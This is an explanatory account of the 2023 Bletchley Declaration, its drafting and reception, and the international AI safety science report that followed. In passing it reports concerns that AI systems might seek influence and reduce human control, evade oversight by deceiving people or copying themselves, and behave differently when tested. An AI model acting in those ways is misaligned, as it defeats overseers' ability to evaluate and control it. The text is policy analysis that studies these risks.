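The countries defined frontier AI much as Britain had, but included narrow systems that could cause harm. They named the same two dangers as Britain, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. They said nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

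In the Declaration's best-known sentence, which comes next, the countries recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They gave no probability or date, did not mention extinction, and did not define "catastrophic", a word they used only once. Governments could agree to this sentence whether they expected a catastrophe or thought one very unlikely.

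The declaration's next paragraph, on regulation and cooperation, accommodated several governments' policies, and no country had to change an existing policy to agree to it. The countries recommended a "pro-innovation" approach, the term Britain had used in its March white paper. They accepted that a country might classify AI by risk, as the EU planned to do in its AI Act. They also noted the relevance of codes of conduct, and the G7 had published one two days earlier.

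The countries said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. They also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency" about developers' plans for dealing with harmful abilities. No company was a party to the Declaration, so these statements were the governments' view of what companies should do.

The first part of the declaration's agenda was to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them. The second was to build "respective risk-based policies", which left regulation mostly to each country. The countries added that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration did not mention the science report that ministers backed the next day.

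The countries ended the declaration by saying they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but they named no host or month. South Korea's summit took place that year, but France's did not.

### Which words commit anyone to anything

Most of the Declaration's verbs express a view: the countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note" and "encourage". The strongest is "resolve", which they used four times.

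| What the countries resolved to do | What they left open |
|---|---|
| Work together to make AI safe and beneficial for all | Any new body or method, since they would use existing forums |
| Intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries | When to act on a risk, which they would do "as appropriate" |
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Its members, its budget and who would run it |
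| Keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research | How often to meet, and how much research to do |

The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the Declaration, counting "context-appropriate", and it usually leaves the decision to each government. If a country joined and then made no AI policy and funded no research, other governments could say it had neglected the agenda, but it could answer that its national circumstances required nothing more. A country would clearly break its commitments only if it stopped taking part in the talks.

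British ministers described the agreement in stronger terms than the Declaration used. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) said the countries had agreed on the urgent need to "understand and collectively manage potential risks". The closest wording in the Declaration is "identify, understand and as appropriate act".

### How the wording changed

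The British government ran the drafting, but it is not clear which officials wrote the text. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would not go into the content of the negotiations, "for obvious reasons". Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led Britain's approach to the summit, according to the Oxford Martin School, but he may not have drafted the Declaration.

Britain had sent the other governments a draft by the middle of October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg story of 19 October, quoted at length from a version dated 16 October. Comparing these extracts with the final text shows what the negotiators changed.

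| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How people should build and use AI | "AI must be designed, developed, deployed" | "AI should be designed, developed, deployed" |
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
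| Systems that need special care | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Measuring risk | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The final text kept the phrase "even catastrophic" and replaced "significant" with "serious", which is if anything a little stronger. Almost every other change made the text milder. The negotiators removed every use of the word "dangerous", which appears four times in the published extracts from the draft.

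The most important change was to the passage on loss of control. The draft included the possibility that an AI system might itself try to gain influence at people's expense, the kind of active resistance that British officials described in their discussion paper. The final wording is broad enough to include that, but it also covers an ordinary malfunction. Misuse and loss of control were also "the most significant" of the frontier risks in the draft, but became sources from which "substantial risks may arise" in the final text.

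No public account establishes who asked for these changes. The European Commission probably did not request the change on loss of control, because Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the agreement to cover advanced systems escaping control. The Commission also wanted a text consistent with EU law and a process for further cooperation, and it got both in the final Declaration.

Some changes may have come late, perhaps after the officials' target date of 25 October. In its announcement on 1 November, the British government still described frontier systems as "potentially dangerous", the phrase from the draft, so whoever wrote it had probably worked from an earlier version.

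### Agreement on the first morning

The countries could agree so early in the summit because their officials had negotiated the text beforehand. The government's announcement of the agreement described that day's talks with companies and experts as still to come. Henshall wrote that the United States and China signed later on the day of the opening session, though that may only be when the news became public.

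The roundtables at Bletchley came too late to shape the declaration, so the civil society groups and academics invited to them could not change it there. Sunak gave a different impression in his closing speech, saying that the participants had first held an open conversation and analysed the latest evidence, and that "yesterday, we agreed and published" the declaration. His account fairly describes the preparations as a whole.

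"Signed" is a loose term for how countries agreed to the Declaration. The official text ends with a list of "the countries represented" and does not call them signatories. Clifford described the Declaration to MPs as a communiqué expressing "the sense of the countries". Ministers and journalists nevertheless said that countries had signed it, and the word is still in use.

### The 28 countries and the EU

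| Region | Countries that joined on 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Europe, including Türkiye | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
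| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

The EU joined as well, which makes 29 parties. Six of its 27 member states also joined in their own right.

Press and official accounts often miscount the countries, mostly because of the EU. The official list places the EU alphabetically between China and France, so anyone who counts every entry as a country gets 29 instead of 28, as Henshall did when he wrote of "29 countries". The UK Government made the opposite mistake in its announcement, where one line mentions 28 countries "including the US, EU and China". Read literally, that would leave only 27. The Declaration adds to the confusion with a closing note that "countries" can include international organisations acting within their powers.

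The number has also changed. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, so there are now 29 countries and the EU.

Most national leaders did not attend the summit, but accounts of the declaration often mistakenly say that they agreed the text. Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope*, for example, reports that "leaders from 28 nations" signed it.

Clifford told MPs that the 28 countries contained most of the world's people and produced most of its wealth. He was right, since they include China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Brazil. They also include the home countries of all the leading AI developers. Russia was the most prominent country not among them.

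### The three hard points

When MPs asked which points in the Declaration and the roundtables had been hardest to agree, Clifford named three subjects on which large questions remained: the open release of models, how much "safety" should cover, and the division between "AI takers and AI makers". Open release was the only one he explicitly said had come up in both, so his answer is weaker evidence that the other two were hard to agree when drafting the Declaration.

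Supporters of open release told the organisers that openly released models are transparent, that anyone can adapt them, and that a few American companies should not control such powerful systems. Opponents replied that nobody can undo a release. Clifford told ChinaTalk that the two sides talk past each other because they have different threats in mind. Supporters often cite Linux, a free operating system that many people inspect for faults. This is a good argument if the worry is hidden flaws in software, but not if the worry is that a criminal will use an ability that works perfectly well.

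National and commercial interests made compromise harder. Clifford called open release "a great strategy when you're behind", since a free model can win users even if it would attract little notice as a closed product. He gave the example of Llama 2, from the American company Meta. China and France both had developers trying to catch up with the American leaders, and the South China Morning Post reported that Wu Zhaohui wanted AI available "on open source terms". Cuéllar thought that most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, but that "a few puritans" would not accept any limits.

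The Declaration does not mention open source, open release or model weights. If a company had published the weights of a frontier model the next day, critics could have quoted the sentence on "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to accuse it of neglect. The company could have quoted the same sentence in its defence, saying that it had tested the model first.

Clifford told MPs there was "a broad range of views" on how much the term "safety" should cover, and Cuéllar described the same disagreement among the delegates. Some did not want a focus on catastrophic risks to distract from bias, disinformation and disruption to jobs. Few people denied that those problems mattered.

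The negotiators settled this by including both kinds of risk. The countries called everyday harms urgent and frontier risks "especially urgent", but drew up an agenda only for frontier risks. In one of the Declaration's four resolutions, they also promised to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing forums. Hawes and Hall were therefore nearly right, but not entirely, when they concluded that the Declaration recognised the everyday concerns but left them out of its resolutions.

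The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment only in a list of fields where people already use AI, and it does not mention job losses. It also omits military AI, although Cuéllar found relative agreement among delegates that the spread of autonomous weapons needed careful attention. The text includes some of the concerns of trade unions and human rights groups, but no plan for dealing with them.

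Clifford told MPs that the few companies able to train the largest models were all based in the United States, London or China. He asked whether it was right for so few companies to control these models if they were as powerful as their makers claimed. He also asked, "Where does the global south fit into this?" According to Cuéllar, some delegates wanted to ensure that people in poorer countries benefited fully from AI and technology transfers.

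The countries answered with general goodwill. They mentioned "bridging the digital divide", welcomed policies that "could help developing countries" build their AI abilities, and used the word "inclusive" six times. But the declaration contained no offer of money, computing power or access to models, and no mention of the concentration of the industry. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda got recognition of the problem and a place in future talks. Because the wealthy countries had promised nothing specific, it would be hard to show later that they had failed to deliver.

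### How people judged it

Supporters emphasized most that the United States and China had agreed to the same text. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) observed that the two countries and the EU seemed "to agree on very little else" at the time. In Hong Kong, Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* quoted a foreign policy expert who hoped that AI and climate change could become "new ballast stones" that steadied relations between Beijing and Washington.

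The two countries had already agreed to a text on AI as members of the G20, which had its own AI principles. This was the first time they had jointly recognised the possibility of catastrophe from the most advanced models. It was still a small step. The security analyst Bill Drexel told Henshall that anyone who thought the two countries were "coming together on AI from this summit" would "miss the forest for the trees". The governance researcher Robert Trager was more hopeful, and thought later summits could help cooperation grow, alongside the G7 and direct talks between the two governments.

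The other main argument for the Declaration was that it gave governments a shared vocabulary. Clifford told MPs that it was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might work together to reduce them. Wu's remarks at the summit fit this account. According to the San Juan Daily Star, he called AI "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency, which is close to the Declaration's statement that nobody fully understands these models. But governments can share a vocabulary without agreeing on how large a risk is, and Sunak went too far if he meant that the world now had a full "shared understanding of the risks".

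Critics found little of substance. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the outcome "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized "a clear lack of steps for regulating the technology". The Blavatnik School of Government's commentary was more sympathetic but also found the text "relatively thin on detail".

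Critics were right that the Declaration lacks detail. It has no deadline, no threshold at which a model becomes too risky, no duty to report anything and no way to enforce it. "Commonplace" fairly describes the opening paragraphs, which would suit almost any international statement on technology, but not the passage on frontier AI. A week earlier, Britain's own officials had described catastrophic loss of control as hypothetical and hotly disputed, so few people could have taken it for granted that 28 governments would put the word "catastrophic" in a joint text.

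Fortune (2023) offered a better description, calling the Declaration "a pretty good snapshot" of how the countries then understood AI's promises and risks, but not a game changer.

### Was vagueness the price of breadth?

Clifford replied to critics that the organisers "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" to bring in China. Hawes and Hall also called the commitments "broad and high level" and said governments would need to do much more to make them meaningful, but they welcomed a text agreed by countries well beyond the rich democracies.

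The changes to the draft support this argument up to a point. Because 28 governments could object, negotiators had a reason to replace contested phrases with ones that everyone would accept. That could explain why they dropped the passage about AI systems seeking influence.

The effort to win wide support does not explain why the Declaration has no binding obligations. The published parts of the October draft contained none either, so there is no sign that Britain proposed firm duties and dropped them to gain more support. The separate testing statement was also voluntary, even though only close partners joined it. A smaller group at Bletchley might have described the danger more bluntly, but it probably would not have made a binding agreement.

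Clifford made a more modest case to ChinaTalk, whose interviewer asked what the legacy would be if the chance for agreement had already passed. He said that without something in writing it would have been "just a window in time", and that settling on some shared language was "small, but it's important". Readers can test that claim against what governments wrote next.

### What survived in later texts

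The next summit, in Seoul, kept much of the Bletchley vocabulary and added detail. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which built on Bletchley but listed innovation and inclusion alongside safety as aims. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement that was more explicit about frontier AI than the Bletchley text. They described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. This brought back the idea that negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft. China did not join the ministers' statement, which fits Clifford's argument about the trade-off in seeking broad agreement but does not prove that China had asked for the cut.

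The summit format outlasted the declaration's wording. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment observed that South Korea and France had organised summits on the British model. But the main statement of the French summit in February 2025 only praised the earlier meetings for their work on safety, and did not repeat the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. China joined that statement, while Britain and the United States declined.

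## How the international science report began

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks, but they did not say how. The next day, their ministers decided that independent experts would review the existing research and report to all the governments at once. Governments that disagree about the facts will struggle to agree on what to do. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew that lesson from climate change, where they saw a shared scientific understanding as an important first step towards collective action.

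### The climate panel

The model for the report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set up in 1988. Scientists from around the world read the published studies, judge how strong the evidence is and summarise it for governments. The IPCC does no research of its own. It calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, it can estimate how much warming would follow from a given level of emissions, but it does not tell governments what level to choose. Negotiators at the UN climate talks can then work from the same estimates.

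An equivalent for AI might assess how much current models help a novice make a pathogen and how good the evidence is. Governments would decide whether to restrict the models.

### Proposals in autumn 2023

France and Canada had announced an international panel on AI in 2018, also inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but it became the more practical Global Partnership on AI. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen revived the idea in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), calling for a body like the IPCC to study AI's risks and benefits, with technology companies taking part alongside scientists.

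Five weeks later, two technology executives published a more detailed plan aimed at the Bletchley summit. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and now ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), a Financial Times article, they argued that lawmakers needed to understand what AI was, how fast it was developing and what its main risks were before regulating it. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, led by computer scientists rather than diplomats, that would regularly report which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. The panel would do no primary research and propose no policies, which they thought would make it cheap to run and help it avoid conflicts of interest.

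Suleyman's company stood to gain if governments studied AI before regulating it, though a panel's findings could also strengthen the case for strict rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wanted to start with something like the IPCC. He hoped governments would later add an international research laboratory and perhaps, eventually, an inspection agency.

On 26 October Sunak said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. He cited the IPCC as his inspiration. No public document shows whose proposal he was following.

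The next day Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out design principles for the body that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the co-authors. They proposed a lasting organisation with stable funding that would protect companies' intellectual property, so that firms would feel able to share detailed information with it.

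Britain got a smaller and quicker project, a single report. The ministers meeting under Michelle Donelan on 2 November, including China's, agreed to support it. Sunak announced that the UN secretary-general also supported it and that every country had promised to nominate experts. The UK government's official statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), lists 29 countries and the EU. Mexico is the one country not on the Declaration's list.

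### The design

As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that persuading him to do it was an achievement for the country. Bengio's team would summarise the best existing research without producing new material or recommending policies. They had to publish it before the next summit, about six months away.

Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the detailed rules. The chair decides the report's scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. An advisory panel, with one nominee from each country and others from the EU and the UN, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. A small secretariat in DSIT handles the administration, collects the panel's comments and advises the chair on making the text useful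 to policymakers.

On 26 October Sunak had said the nominated panel would publish the report, but under the final design the panel only advises. Experts chosen by some thirty governments would have found it hard to agree on a long text in six months, so the change made the deadline realistic.

Clifford expected the nominees to be mostly academics from outside government, which he said would let all 28 countries take part equally. A country with no large AI company can still nominate a good computer scientist. But the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* lists a panel of 32 that also included officials, among them Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer.

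### Four differences from the IPCC

Clifford told MPs that officials were "slightly careful about the analogy" with the IPCC because it did not fit in some ways. He did not specify how, but the two bodies differ in at least four respects.

| | IPCC | AI science report |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Member governments | The chair, after hearing the panel |
| Length of a cycle | Several years | Six months for the interim report, then about a year |
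| State of the science | Well-tested physics and long records | A young field with disputed forecasts |
| Who holds the data | Mostly public bodies | Mostly private companies |

After climate scientists finish their final draft, governments comment on its summary, then meet to approve the summary line by line and accept the full report (IPCC, 2024). In a separate factsheet, the IPCC (2024) says this endorsement underpins the report's authority. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. However, the procedure takes time and gives each government a chance to soften the wording.

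Bengio can overrule his panel. Members who still disagree may have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. This lets the writers work faster and more bluntly, but it gives governments less of a stake in the result. The report is publicised as having the backing of more than 30 countries and organisations, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government.

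In 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the second report but declined to support the final version. The country had nominated a panel member for the first report but is not on the list of those that did so for the second. The IPCC's governments work by consensus, so a refusal like this could have delayed their summary. The AI report still came out on schedule, but without the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

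The IPCC's fifth assessment cycle ran from 2007 to 2014. A seven-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI. Seven years before the Bletchley summit, researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT runs on.

Climate scientists can explain warming with physics tested for more than a century, but nobody has a comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. The British rules therefore require writers to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. The rules also allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because waiting for review would exclude much of the recent work.

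This difference is smaller than it looks because the IPCC also began before the main question was settled. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect the human contribution to warming beyond doubt. An expert body can be useful while its subject is still in dispute, provided it reports the disagreement honestly.

Another difference from climate science is that AI models may behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

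Public agencies run most of the world's weather stations and climate satellites and share the measurements, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. Suleyman and Schmidt knew this, and hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation that companies should share what they knew. If that failed, the body could at least collect what was already public.

The Bletchley report has to rely mainly on public information, since its writers summarise existing research and cannot require companies to provide anything. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. Reviewers can correct mistakes, but they have no duty to reveal private test results. This limited access is the most serious of the four differences, because a better procedure or a faster timetable would not remove it.

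Officials probably had a diplomatic reason for caution as well. The IPCC is a permanent body with UN backing and its own member governments. Britain had arranged one report, and presenting it as an equivalent would have raised questions about why a single country was running it. Bengio also described the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The two share a basic method, which is to review research for governments without telling them what to do.

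### The host's choice of chair

Britain chose Bengio as chair before his panel existed, whereas the IPCC's member governments elect their chair. He already sat on the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce and had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Anyone who doubted the danger of catastrophe could reasonably worry about giving him final say over the text, especially since the British government supplied the secretariat and owned the copyright.

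Defenders can answer that the other countries agreed he should lead the work, as the UK government announced on 2 November. The rules also require openness about contributors' interests and writers with a range of views. The senior advisers on the 2026 edition include the sceptic Arvind Narayanan as well as Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried.

In March 2026 the 40 members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, whom Britain had not chosen, elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Their vote is good evidence that experts well beyond Britain have confidence in him, though it does not justify the way Britain appointed him.

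The secretariat still has close ties to both the host and the chair. When the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out, the British government said it would provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later, nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the second edition worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five worked for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

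### Keeping up with the technology

Bengio met his first deadline when the interim report came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It covered general-purpose AI, and the UK government said the final version would include evidence from industry and civil society. The table's numbers for the interim report come from *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues. The other numbers come from the abstracts of Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its successor, and from PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

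| Publication | Date | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Two "Key Updates" | October and November 2025 | More than 100 | As for the full report |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

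Any such report can go out of date before it appears, as the first full edition did. Writing finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult reasoning tests. Bengio had to add a note about the results before publication.

Bengio and his lead writers came close to conceding the point in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Their example was the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete by themselves half the time. In January 2025 the best systems managed tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and by August they managed tasks of more than two hours, a threefold increase in seven months. If that rate continued, the length would grow more than sixfold before the next annual edition came out.

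They responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The objection is strongest for test scores, which go out of date within months. Other findings last longer. The ways safety tests can fail, for example, do not change with every new model, and a minister needs to know them when deciding whether to rely on companies' tests. The 2026 edition also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Sunak had used the lack of knowledge as a reason not to legislate, but the report he commissioned presents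 waiting as a risk too.

### Two scientific panels

The UN had launched its own advisory body on AI before the summit, so Britain seemed to be duplicating the UN's work. Britain replied that the report would supply evidence to that body. The UN's advisers also had a different role, as a temporary group working on policy, and they finished in 2024.

Lehuedé, the Cambridge researcher who had criticised the summit's agenda, also objected to Sunak calling the panel "truly global" when Britain had invited only a few countries. The 30 countries that nominated experts are under a sixth of the UN's 193 members. The writers are even less representative, as nearly all of those with a named institution in the 2026 edition worked in Europe or North America. Countries on the panel could comment on drafts but did not have an equal part in producing them.

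Others worried more about coordination than about who was in charge. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argued that there was "no IPCC for AI", only a patchwork of institutions, reports and declarations that might not work together fast enough.

The overlap became more serious in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly created a permanent scientific panel. It chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, with no more than two of any nationality. The panel reports every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so in that respect the panel is closer to the Bletchley report than to the IPCC.

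The United Nations says the panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and contrasts it with "one-off reports". The panel can fairly claim to be more global than the British project, but that project was not a one-off. By the time the panel first met, in March 2026, Bengio's team had published an interim report, two full editions and two updates.

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. This brought the report back towards the narrow agenda Britain had set for its summit, but the reason for leaving out other harms was more convincing this time because a UN panel had a mandate to study them.

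Bengio now leads one project and co-leads the other, and Gill, who was on the first advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. This overlap should help the projects avoid repeating each other's work, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with findings on subjects from economics to child safety. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio's other team had described much the same dilemma in February. The UN, however, presented its report to a different audience, at a meeting in Geneva that was open to every member state, including the many that Britain had not invited to Bletchley.

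## Was the summit domestic politics or industry influence?

Sunak said he convened the summit because AI was becoming dangerous and governments had to deal with it together. Observers suggested three less flattering explanations: that he wanted votes or a place in history, that he wanted technology companies to invest in Britain, or that those companies and a small circle of advisers had steered him. All four could be partly true, but each implies something about how Sunak would have acted in 2023, which readers can compare with what he did.

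### Votes

In autumn 2023 the Conservatives were far behind in the polls and an election was approaching, so Sunak had an obvious reason to look for a subject on which he seemed capable. His staff certainly presented AI as part of the party's pitch. The photograph above Gill's comment for the Institute for Government shows him giving his Royal Society speech in front of the Conservative slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". This is evidence of how his team promoted the policy in late October, but much weaker evidence of why he had announced a summit twenty weeks earlier.

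Sunak seems unlikely to have convened the summit to win votes. Gill thought it was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner", and the Institute for Government doubted afterwards that voters would notice it much. Sunak also took the less popular side on regulation, since most people told pollsters that the government was doing too little. He invited China despite protests from prominent Conservatives, when he needed his party's support.

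Gill raised the more modest possibility that the summit was a welcome distraction from problems at home. Sunak needed only a few days of good headlines for that, and he got them. The Institute for Government noted that driverless cars and possible cancer cures had dominated prime-time news coverage, instead of stories about machines making people obsolete. But those headlines were little to show for five months of work and £27.7 million, and the Conservatives lost the election the following July. The search for votes better explains how the government presented the summit than why it decided to hold one.

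### Legacy

Gill found a personal motive more plausible. With perhaps less than a year left in office, Sunak might have concluded that AI was "his best chance at a lasting legacy". Gill thought this could explain why Sunak rushed to hold an international summit before settling Britain's own policy.

If so, we would expect Sunak to have tried to be first and to leave something permanent behind. He did both, by hosting the first summit of its kind, making the Taskforce permanent and lining up the next two hosts. The invitation to China also fits, because a meeting of both leading AI powers would be more memorable than a meeting of allies. But a prime minister who sincerely expected much more powerful models in 2024 would have done the same things. Gill accepted this, and wrote that Sunak should also be taken at his word.

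The two explanations differ more clearly over legislation. If Sunak was thinking mainly of his legacy, he had good reason to pass Britain's first law on frontier AI. The King's Speech, five days after the summit, was his last chance to propose one before the election, but he did not do so. He may have disliked regulation more than he wanted a legacy, but his choice counts somewhat against legacy as the main motive.

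### Investment

Sunak openly sought investment. He courted technology companies in his London Tech Week speech, and the press release announcing the summit also covered Palantir's new headquarters. When he appointed Hogarth to run the Taskforce, his statement, published by the UK government, began with AI's potential to grow the economy and improve public services before turning to safety. On 26 October he announced the AI Safety Institute alongside measures to exploit the technology, including what Gill described as a £2.5 billion investment in computing power for businesses and researchers.

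Clifford, an investor himself, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people often asked him why he was emphasising safety rather than innovation. He answered that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". In their white paper, ministers had made the same argument about trust. If it is right, a policy that promotes safety also promotes investment.

Investment does not seem to have been the summit's main aim, though. None of its four official results was an investment, and investors had a preparatory event but no session in the programme itself. The £2.5 billion was public spending, not money that companies had agreed to bring to Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen London for new offices before the summit. The prime minister also quoted a warning of human extinction and let his officials ask for companies' model weights, which he is unlikely to have done if he only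 wanted to please technology companies.

This test is imperfect because companies take years to decide where to invest, and the summit could have influenced a firm that never said so. The government's wish for investment also shows in officials' decision to drop their request for model weights. TIME reported that ministers were reluctant to offend companies whose money they wanted. So the wish for investment seems to have limited how hard Britain pressed the industry, but it does not explain why Sunak chose to focus on extreme risk.

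### The allegations against the Taskforce

Shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a campaigning journalism non-profit, alleged that the Taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* contains largely the same findings, so the two amount to one source.

The Citizens argued that big technology companies benefited from talk of a distant apocalypse, because it drew attention away from the harm they were already doing and helped them shut out competitors. It also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Donors linked to the movement fund a lot of research on AI catastrophe.

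| Person | Role in 2023 | Ties the campaigners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Envoy, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
| Paul Christiano | Member of the advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021, and advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 |
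| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the advisory board | His research institute, Mila, received three Google grants worth $10 million in total from 2016 |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the Taskforce's research | About $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |

The campaigners based their allegations of influence on facts about money and careers. They mostly raised the influence itself as a question, such as what part Clifford's connections had played in his selection, and offered no evidence that any of these ties had changed a decision.

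Clifford's case is the most serious because, as envoy, he was dealing with two investors in his own company, Hassabis and Suleyman. Hassabis ran one of the three laboratories that were negotiating with Britain over access. Suleyman ran Inflection, one of the nine companies at Sunak's testing session, and was campaigning for an international panel on AI safety. Their investment did not give Clifford a share in DeepMind's profits, but the head of an investment company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its investors.

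The case against Bengio is weaker. He had signed the pause letter, which applied to Google's laboratory as much as any other, and this would be odd if he were favouring Google as a donor. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, but grants to academics normally pay for research and staff. Funders may also support people who already worry about AI without changing their minds.

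The government named its advisory board in September, three months after Sunak announced the summit and a few days after ministers published its objectives, so Christiano and Bengio could not have used their seats to bring about either decision. They might have given advice informally before then. The campaigners' findings do not mention Henry de Zoete, who was much closer to Sunak.

### What the government disclosed

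The government's main public answer before the summit concerned Hogarth. The share sales it announced with his appointment also covered companies making safety tools, and safeguards were to apply from the start of his role. For everyone else, the Taskforce promised only, in its first report, that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times asked the department what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and says it received no response.

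The public could not check Hogarth's arrangements until 18 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). The updated register (2025) gives fuller details. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

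Officials fixed the price of the shares Hogarth sold at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit if the Taskforce's work or the summit later made Anthropic more valuable. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. These were strong protections against financial gain, and publishing them in 2023 would have given the government a better answer to its critics.

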